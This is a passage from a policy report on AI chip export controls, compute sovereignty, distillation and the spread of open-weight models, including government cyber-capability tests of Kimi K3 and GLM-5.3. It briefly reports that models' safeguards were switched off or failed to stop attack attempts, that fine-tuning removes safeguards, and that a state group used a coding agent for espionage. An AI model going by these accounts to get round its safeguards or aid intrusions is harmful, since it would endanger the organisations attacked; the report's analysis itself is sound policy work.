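Buying accelerators and running them at home is much quicker. OpenAI's proposal to let friendly countries buy American chips without a cap would have made this easier. Britain's AI Growth Zones, areas with easier access to power and planning permission, have attracted £28 billion of private investment, 37 times the price of the new supercomputer.

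The objection is that a foreign-run data centre improves a country's position on only one of the three levels, territory, and leaves it dependent on others for the operator and the chips. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth Making in the AI Race* calls what the American companies sell "sovereignty as a service". Hawkins and colleagues add that the host country bears the local burden on energy, water and land, whoever owns the machines.

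Whether a nearby foreign-run data centre is enough depends on what the government fears. It helps a hospital worried about a cut cable or a dispute over where its patients' records are held, but it does little against an order from the operator's own government. A local operator with purchased chips protects against such an order, as long as the chips have arrived.

### Pooling with allies

A group of countries can afford computing power that none could alone. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps what it depends on at each layer, spreads its purchases over several suppliers and partners, and insists on common standards so that it can move its work elsewhere. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, proposes pooled compute as the minimum. It argues that rules for AI have little effect if the state behind them has no fallback,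 and that a shared reserve would make dependence reversible.

If Valdria and three neighbours each put in the $120 million Valdria had set aside for machines, their $480 million would buy 9,600 to 16,000 accelerators at the prices used before. Each country could use the whole cluster for a quarter of the time, which would allow training runs too large for the 2,400 to 4,000 accelerators it could buy alone.

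But if the cluster were at a single site, three of the four countries would have their reserve abroad. In a crisis, when everyone needs it at once, the host could put its own needs first. The partners could split the machines between two sites and fix each country's share by treaty, though this would be somewhat less efficient. All four would still depend on chips sold by the same American vendor and made by the same Taiwanese foundry, so pooling spreads the cost of compute much better than it spreads the risk.

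### Faster power and permits

Infrastructure was the largest topic in the Institute for Progress's count of the American submissions. Many of the developers' requests concerned electricity. OpenAI proposed "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits and a law to expand power lines, modelled on the act that funded the interstate highways. Anthropic asked for a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027.

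The case for faster permits is strong in a producer state. Its companies already get chips first, and builders can take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, so a slow grid connection may well be what delays them. In a dependent state, faster permits shorten the wait for a building but not for the accelerators inside it, and the company that benefits is often foreign. Residents may also object to losing their say over a nearby data centre that uses as much power as a town.

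The EU is trying to expand its computing capacity quickly while keeping control over it. The European Commission announced its Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The proposal would also sort cloud services into four tiers. A tier's usefulness to a buyer depends on whether its rules cover the location of the servers, the operator or the hardware. A rule that the servers must be in the EU would admit every American cloud with a site in Frankfurt or Dublin. A rule that the operator must be European would favour companies such as OVHcloud and exclude the largest providers, whose services many ministries already use. If a tier also required European accelerators, hardly any service could meet it, because the European clouds also run on Nvidia's chips.

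## Deciding which countries may buy advanced chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who needs a licence for advanced chips based on the chip's performance, its destination and where the buyer's parent company is based. A French cloud company can order Nvidia's best accelerators without an American licence, but a Brazilian one has needed a licence since 19 November 2026. The United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022.

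### Rating the chip and placing the buyer

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which corresponds to about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The ratings below come from The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

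| Chip | TPP | BIS policy on sales to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Blocked |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | Blocked |

TPP alone can be misleading, because a chip running a trained model often has to wait for data from its memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and in early 2025 its computing power was low enough to escape the controls. Yet its faster memory made it 20% faster than the H100 at inference, according to the Institute for Progress. BIS now uses both TPP and memory bandwidth for China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the ceilings for case-by-case review are a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which the MI325X narrowly meets.

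BIS also sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and BIS treats Macau the same way. Until November 2026, exporters needed licences to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed a licence to ship them anywhere in the world if the buyer's ultimate parent company was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. Alibaba therefore cannot avoid the rule by ordering through a German subsidiary. The controls also cover resale from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country.

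### Smuggling and renting

BIS can refuse a licence but has trouble tracking chips after they leave the United States. Smugglers have hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and among live lobsters, according to Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage*. More often they set up companies in third countries to place ordinary orders. The Institute for Progress cites one smuggled shipment worth almost twice BIS's budget for enforcing export controls.

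A Chinese company could also rent time on chips abroad. In October 2023 BIS barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not say whether this covered a data centre that rented computing power to such a company. BIS had earlier advised that computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips.

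### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). It also covered the weights of closed models.

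Close allies, known as Tier 1, were exempt. Most other countries were in Tier 2, and each could buy only a limited amount of computing power. The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025) reports that companies in those countries could exceed the national limits if they accepted security and human rights standards. China and the other embargoed countries remained under the existing restrictions.

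Each customer in Tier 2 could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the cap. That allowance equalled about 1,700 H100s, or $40 million worth of chips. If Valdria had been in Tier 2, its order of 2,400 to 4,000 accelerators would have exceeded the allowance even with H100s. The allowance would have covered only 747 of the newer B200s. Because the limit was set in TPP, it would have allowed fewer chips each year as chips got faster, without any change to the rule.

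Nvidia called the framework "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Most of the framework's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, also the deadline for public comments. The White House's request for submissions on the AI Action Plan closed two months earlier, so many respondents used their replies to argue about the framework.

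### What the submissions asked for

Anthropic (2025) wanted a stricter framework. It asked the administration to control exports of the H20, lower the 1,700-chip allowance and spend more on enforcement at BIS. It also proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with Washington before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

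The Institute for Progress explained that the allowance was a weakness because a smuggler could set up 60 shell companies, order 1,700 chips through each, and import about 100,000 H100s, as many as the largest data centres then under construction would hold. It proposed a much lower allowance in suspected smuggling hotspots, with the full 1,700 only for chips that had security features such as geolocation.

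A server at a known place can verify roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a feasibility study of this method and a trial chip registry at BIS. Location checks would help catch a chip moved from Malaysia to China, but would not detect a Chinese customer renting a chip that stays in Malaysia. The institute therefore also wanted American cloud providers to report their sales to Chinese entities.

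*The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues at CNAS, 2025) likewise recommended improving the controls to keep leading AI chips from adversaries.

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google supported the framework's security goals but thought the rules put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It wanted quicker licensing and "balanced" controls that preserved American companies' access to legitimate markets. It gave no figures for the burden but promised a detailed analysis by 15 May.

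The U.S. Chamber of Commerce took a similar view. According to the American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, it asked for controls that kept American businesses competitive. The Chamber's *AI Exports Program Comments*, submitted to a later consultation, again argued for protecting national security "without excessive restrictions on beneficial U.S. business activity".

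The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) had already joined four other trade groups in a letter opposing a draft of the framework. The groups warned that it could alienate allies and push them towards other suppliers, which would help America's adversaries. SIIA added in its submission that heavy-handed controls might hurt American competitiveness more than they hurt rivals.

These positions follow commercial interests fairly closely. Google sells cloud services around the world, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips. The think tanks sell neither cloud services nor AI models, yet the Institute for Progress conceded much of the industry's case. It wrote that blanket bans weaken American firms in the short term and encourage foreign companies to design products without American parts in the long term. It proposed exempting chips with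 security features to reduce both harms. It also wanted those features to exclude "kill switches", which would destroy foreign buyers' trust.

Both sides wanted a stronger BIS. Google wanted the bureau to use AI to monitor supply chains and counter smuggling, and the Chamber also supported better funding. The Institute for Progress suggested paying whistleblowers from the fines BIS collects. BIS had asked Congress for an extra $32 million for 2025, less than the value of one 1,700-chip order that needed no licence.

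Two days before the comment deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would revoke the framework and replace it later (The Washington Times, 2025). Officials never enforced the framework, and the replacement took eighteen months.

### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS relaxed its review policy the following month. Exporters had to test the chips in the United States and show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, and the buyers had to screen their own customers. The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

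The Institute for Progress had wanted to restrict any data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth above two terabytes a second, but the new ceiling for licensed sales was more than three times that. A year after Anthropic and the think tanks asked for a ban on the H20, the US government was licensing a far better chip.

By May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips out of about 3.44 million requested, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), a German news summary. BIS refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million accelerators for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that month that about ten Chinese companies could each buy up to 75,000 H200s, but that Nvidia had not delivered any and Chinese firms had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

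In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That would be roughly 100,000 chips at about $23,500 each, the price Anthropic's figures imply for an H100. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China but gave no reason.

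### The November 2026 rule

A day earlier, BIS had released the replacement for Biden's framework. It formally removed the old worldwide licence requirement and imposed the new one for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. Exporters also need a licence for the United Arab Emirates, unless the transaction involves only entities that the American government has approved in advance.

The rule also covers rented computing power. An exporter needs a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives companies from China or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to 758 H100s or 334 B200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting its capacity between them.

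The exporter has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the operator will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. A Valdrian state cloud with 2,400 H100s would need a licence before it rented a third of them to a Chinese-owned carmaker, and its American supplier would also ask about its other customers.

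A new US rule extends control over advanced chips beyond their sale. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if the operator starts to serve Chinese customers above the limit. Operators that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chips. Before the rule, foreign buyers could use installed chips largely as they liked.

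BIS now reads its 2023 rule as covering any data centre, however small, that sells more than half its compute to a Chinese company, and argues that this was always the law. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies that interpreted the rule more narrowly to disclose their violations voluntarily. This could embarrass exporters who relied on the bureau's earlier advice about computing services.

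A court might not accept the change. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

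The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users.

### Subsidiaries and foundries

Chinese companies might still get chips by changing their ownership structure. A developer could move its headquarters to Singapore, or spin off a company it still controlled, so that the ultimate parent no longer appeared to be Chinese. Partly for this reason, the November rule requires data centres to check for indirect ownership and control.

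BIS also keeps a list of foreign companies that face special restrictions. It has again suspended a separate rule that would extend those restrictions to the companies' affiliates, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026). The suspension probably matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, because a Chinese parent company already triggers a licence requirement for those chips.

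A Chinese company could also design its own accelerator and order it from a foundry abroad under another firm's name. The foundry sees the circuit design but may not know who will use the chip. In January 2025 BIS therefore told foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips were controlled. They could overcome the presumption if the chip had an approved designer, an approved packaging company or an authorised designer that met set criteria (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

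The November rule narrows these routes and requires a licence worldwide for certain advanced chips if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Only companies from Taiwan and two groups of partner countries can qualify as authorised. Israel is in neither group, so its designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

### Does denial slow a rival?

The controls have clearly limited China's hardware. One sign is that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had little reason to exaggerate the success of an American policy, yet he said that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.

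Chinese models are much closer to American ones than this hardware gap suggests. If compute were all that mattered, a developer with 7% of a rival's compute could match the rival's current models only after better algorithms had halved the compute required nearly four times. At eight months per halving, that would take about 31 months. Yet the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks.

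Part of the explanation is that the calculation is too simple. Chinese developers do not have to train at Horinger. They also rent chips abroad and learn from published research and the outputs of American models. Older chips also helped. In written answers to Congress, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) noted that DeepSeek reported training the model underlying R1 on Nvidia H800s, which it had probably bought before the October 2023 controls covered them.

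The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that DeepSeek succeeded because the 2022 controls were too weak, and that the effects of stronger controls will compound over time. If so, China should fall further behind as its old chips wear out. In March 2025 the institute put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American systems. The recent figure for cyber tasks, which covers a narrower set of skills, is about the same, so the gap does not yet appear to be growing.

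The institute has better support for its other argument. It estimates that AI companies spend 60% to 80% of their compute on serving users, so a shortage of chips forces them to choose between research and deployment. Chinese companies asked for 3.44 million American chips in a few months and rent compute abroad on a large scale, which suggests that they could use much more compute than they have. Denying China chips seems to limit how much AI it can run more than it limits the quality of its best models. This still matters for security, because a state that can run a million copies of a model has a great advantage over one that can run fifty thousand.

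### Does selling keep a rival dependent?

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the H200 sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wanted the world's AI systems built on American technology. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials also hoped managed sales would slow China's push for its own chips.

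Nvidia had about 95% of China's advanced chip market before the controls tightened. Washington used that dependence when it cut off supply, and Beijing has since tried to avoid being so dependent again. Even before the American approval took effect, Chinese regulators were considering whether to make companies buy domestic accelerators as a condition of importing H200s. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) cites a report that Chinese officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research.

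The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are strong evidence that selling chips does not create dependence when the buyer's government refuses it. Chinese companies wanted the chips, and some bought thousands when they could, so sales might have slowed Huawei if Beijing had allowed them freely. But Beijing controls China's imports, so a policy that relies on its cooperation is fragile.

The industry's warning about lost markets is also weaker now than it was in early 2025. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of demand for the company's newest chips. While memory is scarce, a chip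 that Nvidia cannot sell in Malaysia goes to another buyer. Malaysian buyers also cannot easily turn to Huawei, which makes too few accelerators to meet demand in China. Both conditions could change once the memory shortage ends and Chinese factories expand.

Janet Egan, one of Chilukuri's co-authors, and Lennart Heim have argued that the United States should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them. An American cloud company can cut off a customer who rents, but nobody can recall a chip once it is in China. The November rule leaves room for this because it does not cover data centres in the United States. Chinese companies short of compute might accept the terms, but their government has already turned away chips they could have kept, so it is unlikely to encourage them to depend on chips that Washington could cut off.

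## Limiting the spread of frontier models

Chip controls limit how many copies of a model a rival can run, but they do not stop the rival from obtaining a particular model or training its own model to have the same skills. A capability can spread through theft of the weights, distillation, open release, paid access from abroad or independent rediscovery, and a policy that blocks one route may do nothing to block another.

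### How a capability spreads

A thief who copies a developer's weights gets the whole model without paying to train it. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, Mahmood described a state-backed Chinese campaign to steal American AI technology. A government can help prevent theft by setting security standards, warning developers about spies and helping them vet their staff. Export licensing doesn't stop theft, because thieves bypass it. After a theft, the government can only try to limit the thief's supply of chips.

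Distillation does not require access to a model's weights. It takes only the model's answers to tens of thousands of questions, according to MeriTalk's *Congress opens inquiry into Chinese AI and data security concerns*. Developers can look for suspicious accounts and close them, and governments can pass warnings between companies or punish the firms responsible. Neither developers nor governments can end distillation while the model is on sale, because customers pay for the answers.

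The developer decides whether to release a model openly. A government can test the model or require a licence before publication, but only if the developer is subject to its laws. The US government, for example, cannot stop Moonshot AI from publishing weights in Beijing.

Paid access lets a foreign customer use a model without holding a copy. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers were using its service. It would not have been able to monitor them this way if they had run the model on their own machines. A government can also order a developer to shut out foreigners, as the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026, though such an order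 excludes allies as well as attackers.

Other developers may also reach the same capability through their own research. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. Both use the same base model, and Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If that is right, a company with a good base model can add a dangerous skill in about two months. Chip controls can slow this work because the extra training needs compute. But no policy can hide that somebody else has already succeeded, which shows rivals that the effort is worthwhile. Such research is also hard to separate from distillation, because a company may use another developer's model to produce its training data.

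### What the submissions proposed

Respondents to the White House's 2025 request disagreed about how far the government should go to protect model weights. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose six members include Amazon, Google and OpenAI, asked in its *FMF Response* (2025) for better ways to measure what models can do, for test facilities at the national laboratories, and for security agencies to share information. The group has its own programme on securing models but did not ask for help against the theft of weights or for binding standards. The Institute for Progress, by contrast, wanted to make strict security a condition of federal help.

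One reason to attach security conditions to federal help with permits is that developers will probably spend too little on security otherwise. A developer pays the full cost of its security, while much of the damage from a theft falls on the rest of the country. But strict security slows research because fewer people can work with the weights, and a developer that could get its permits without federal help could ignore the conditions.

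A research laboratory at MIT wrote that neither open nor closed licensing would keep AI from determined adversaries with enough resources, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say*. That may be true in the long run, but a theft that takes two years does much less harm than one that takes a week.

Most of the respondents in the same article wanted more openness. The Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for freely reusable software, hoped to have as many people as possible working on the next breakthrough. IBM argued that a large community of outsiders would find and fix a model's faults. OpenAI appealed to American influence, writing that developers in friendly countries will build "on American rails" if they can get good open models.

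Restricting releases of American models might not slow China. A contributor to Just Security, an online forum on security law, argued in August 2026 that restrictions would instead push the world's governments, universities and start-ups towards Chinese models, since most will never be able to build their own.

IBM's argument works well for ordinary software, because the maker can send every user a correction. It works less well for model weights, because the people who most want the faulty version can keep it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also points out that users can get round a published model's built-in safeguards by training it further.

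Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a middle position, arguing that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. This seems the most sensible course for a country that develops frontier models. The review would have to happen before publication, because a finding of danger after release would come too late. It would also not bind developers in other countries.

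### What export controls can still do after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints, meaning places where the user still needs something from a supplier who can refuse.

Governments can limit the use of a large open model by controlling the compute needed to run it. The 64 accelerators that Kimi K3 needs would cost $2 million to $3 million at the prices Woodward and Rogoyski give, so most users will rent them. Governments can therefore restrict chip exports and rented compute, as the US Commerce Department did in November 2026, and regulate companies that host the model for others. They can also control weights that a developer in their territory has not yet published. Controls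 on compute don't limit the use of a small open model that runs on an office computer.

The American framework of January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but excluded weights that developers had published. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left most open AI development outside the controls. The exclusion was practical, since officials could hardly enforce a licence requirement on a file that anyone can download. But it had the perverse result that a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to a single foreign customer, yet could have published them without one.

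Extending licences to open models would require developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access. Another article in Just Security therefore recommends judging models one by one.

### Are model weights speech?

An American licence requirement for publishing weights could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", in which the government has to approve something before anyone may publish it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

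No person writes model weights or can read them, so a judge might not consider them speech. On the other hand, researchers publish weights to share their results, and courts have protected computer code before. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, that the source code of an encryption program was speech and that the export licensing rules of the time were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. Even a binding decision would not have settled the status of weights, because people write and read source code.

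Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. In earlier cases about licensing speech, courts have required the government to decide quickly, allow prompt review by a judge, and carry the burden of proof. A regime with these protections would be more likely to survive if a court later ruled that weights are speech. Officials would also need test results within weeks, so they would have to test the model before the developer asked to publish it.

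### Measuring the gap with Kimi K3

How much these limits matter depends on how close open models are to the closed ones that governments want to protect. The best public measurements come from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, just before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights.

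*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent security flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

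| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete intrusions | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American average on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model for cyber tasks, scored 24% and reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3 was therefore clearly better than earlier open models but well short of the frontier.

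The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

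Even a success rate of one in ten may be enough for a patient attacker. If attempts were independent, 22 would give a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds seven times in ten would need two for about the same chance. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a full-length run at about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 22 runs would cost about $1,000. Part of the gap between open and closed models is therefore in cost and in how much noise the attacker makes. Noise would matter a great deal in a network with alert defenders, which neither institute simulated.

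The institutes also measure the gap in time, by finding the closed model that a new open model matches and counting the months between their releases. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short cyber tasks, and one about seven months older on simulated networks. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. CAISI (2026) also found a four-month gap for cyber skills, but a six-month gap for GLM-5.2's abilities overall.

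GLM-5.3 soon overtook Kimi K3. Z.ai was worried enough about its new model's hacking skills to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, which Anthropic had refused to release generally. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* also reports a test by Irregular, a security firm, in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3 seems to have nearly caught up with Mythos in building single attacks, but still trails the best American models in long operations. American officials put it about four months behind overall in cyber skills.

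### What a few months' lead is worth

AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time" for defenders. Anthropic tried to use this time in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, the company's paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concluded that comparable models were now publicly available.

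The lead protects people only if defenders finish their repairs before it runs out, and repairing flaws takes longer than finding them. Suppose Valdria takes two months to negotiate access to a new closed model, a month to test its hospitals' computers and six months to replace the software that fails, or nine months in all. With a lead of seven months, attackers would have comparable tools for two months before the repairs were complete, and with a lead of four they would have them for five. Valdria would do better to start at once on unpatched systems and default passwords, which can be found without a frontier model and which Woodward and Rogoyski identify as the weaknesses behind the campaigns observed so far.

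Restricting access to a closed model also disadvantages some defenders. Organisations without access may have nothing comparable until an open model appears, and attackers get that model on the same day. Organisations with access benefit less as the closed model's lead over open models shrinks.

Contributors to Lawfare overstated the case in July 2026 when they called it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead. A four-month lead is enough for a company that can patch its software in two months. But the lead shrank by two to three months in about a year, and a policy that assumes a fixed six-month lead is already out of date for cyber tasks.

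### American companies on Chinese models

Many American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) investigated why for seven months. They obtained documents and briefings from the holiday-rental company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on 20 November.

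Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. All three told the committees that they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text. It also cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of OpenRouter's American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

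That share covers OpenRouter users, not the whole American market. These users are shopping around, so they are probably more sensitive to price than a bank with an OpenAI contract. The figure also misses companies that run open models on their own machines, so the chairmen think it could greatly understate the use of Chinese models.

The chairmen compare the models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that Chinese developers, who are running at a loss with state support, will make customers dependent and then raise prices. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

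The comparison is only partly convincing. Unlike a radio on a tower, a renamed and retrained model inside another product is hard to trace. But the chairmen themselves estimate that replacing a model takes months, and a company that holds a copy can keep using it if the supplier raises the price of the next one.

Uren finds the warnings about security "a bit handwavy", because any AI system may have flaws that tests miss. DoorDash, for example, already treats all output from its models as untrusted. The chairmen have a stronger case about attackers using Chinese models. They cite breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026. According to press reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made testing tool running a DeepSeek model. Banning Chinese models from American offices would not have prevented these breaches.

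Both Uren and the chairmen want an American alternative. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include a national open-weight initiative with public compute, shared testing and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Such access amounts to distillation with permission. It would be the cheapest way to catch up with the Chinese models, but the frontier developers would be helping to create free competitors to their own products.

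The main objection to American open models is that anyone can use them, including the Chinese military and the people who attacked the Korean banks. The initiative could reduce that risk by releasing models that are some way behind the frontier. Airbnb, for example, wants a cheap model that answers customers politely and doesn't need one that can write software exploits. A company may also have its own reasons to give such a model away. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points to the familiar strategy of making one product cheap to raise demand for another, which would suit a seller of chips or cloud services.

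### Claims and bills on distillation

Washington's other response is to punish distillation. In April 2026 the White House accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and the House chairmen report that federal investigators found Chinese developers collecting the models' answers through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The chairmen conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation.

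The evidence that distillation happened is stronger than the evidence that it explains most of the progress. The chairmen put some of their material in a classified annex, which outsiders cannot check. Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the American models on ExploitBench, which presumably would not have happened if Moonshot AI had copied them wholesale. The Decoder suggests that distillation may itself explain the shortfall. One possible reason is that American models on public sale often refuse to demonstrate attacks, so a copyist would learn little about attacks from them. American data-labelling companies also sell training data to Chinese developers, and a law against distillation would not cover that trade.

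Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would punish foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a separate bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

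Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". According to a Lawfare contributor, more than 230 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions could deter a global company such as Alibaba, but they would not make anyone delete a model that already exists.

China has also begun to consider limits on the spread of its models. In July 2026 Chinese officials were reportedly discussing export controls on model weights with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. By October the government had proposed new rules. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, sees the proposal as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now. If China stopped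 its developers from publishing their best weights, it would close a route of proliferation that American law cannot reach.

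## Restricting foreign access to a model: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

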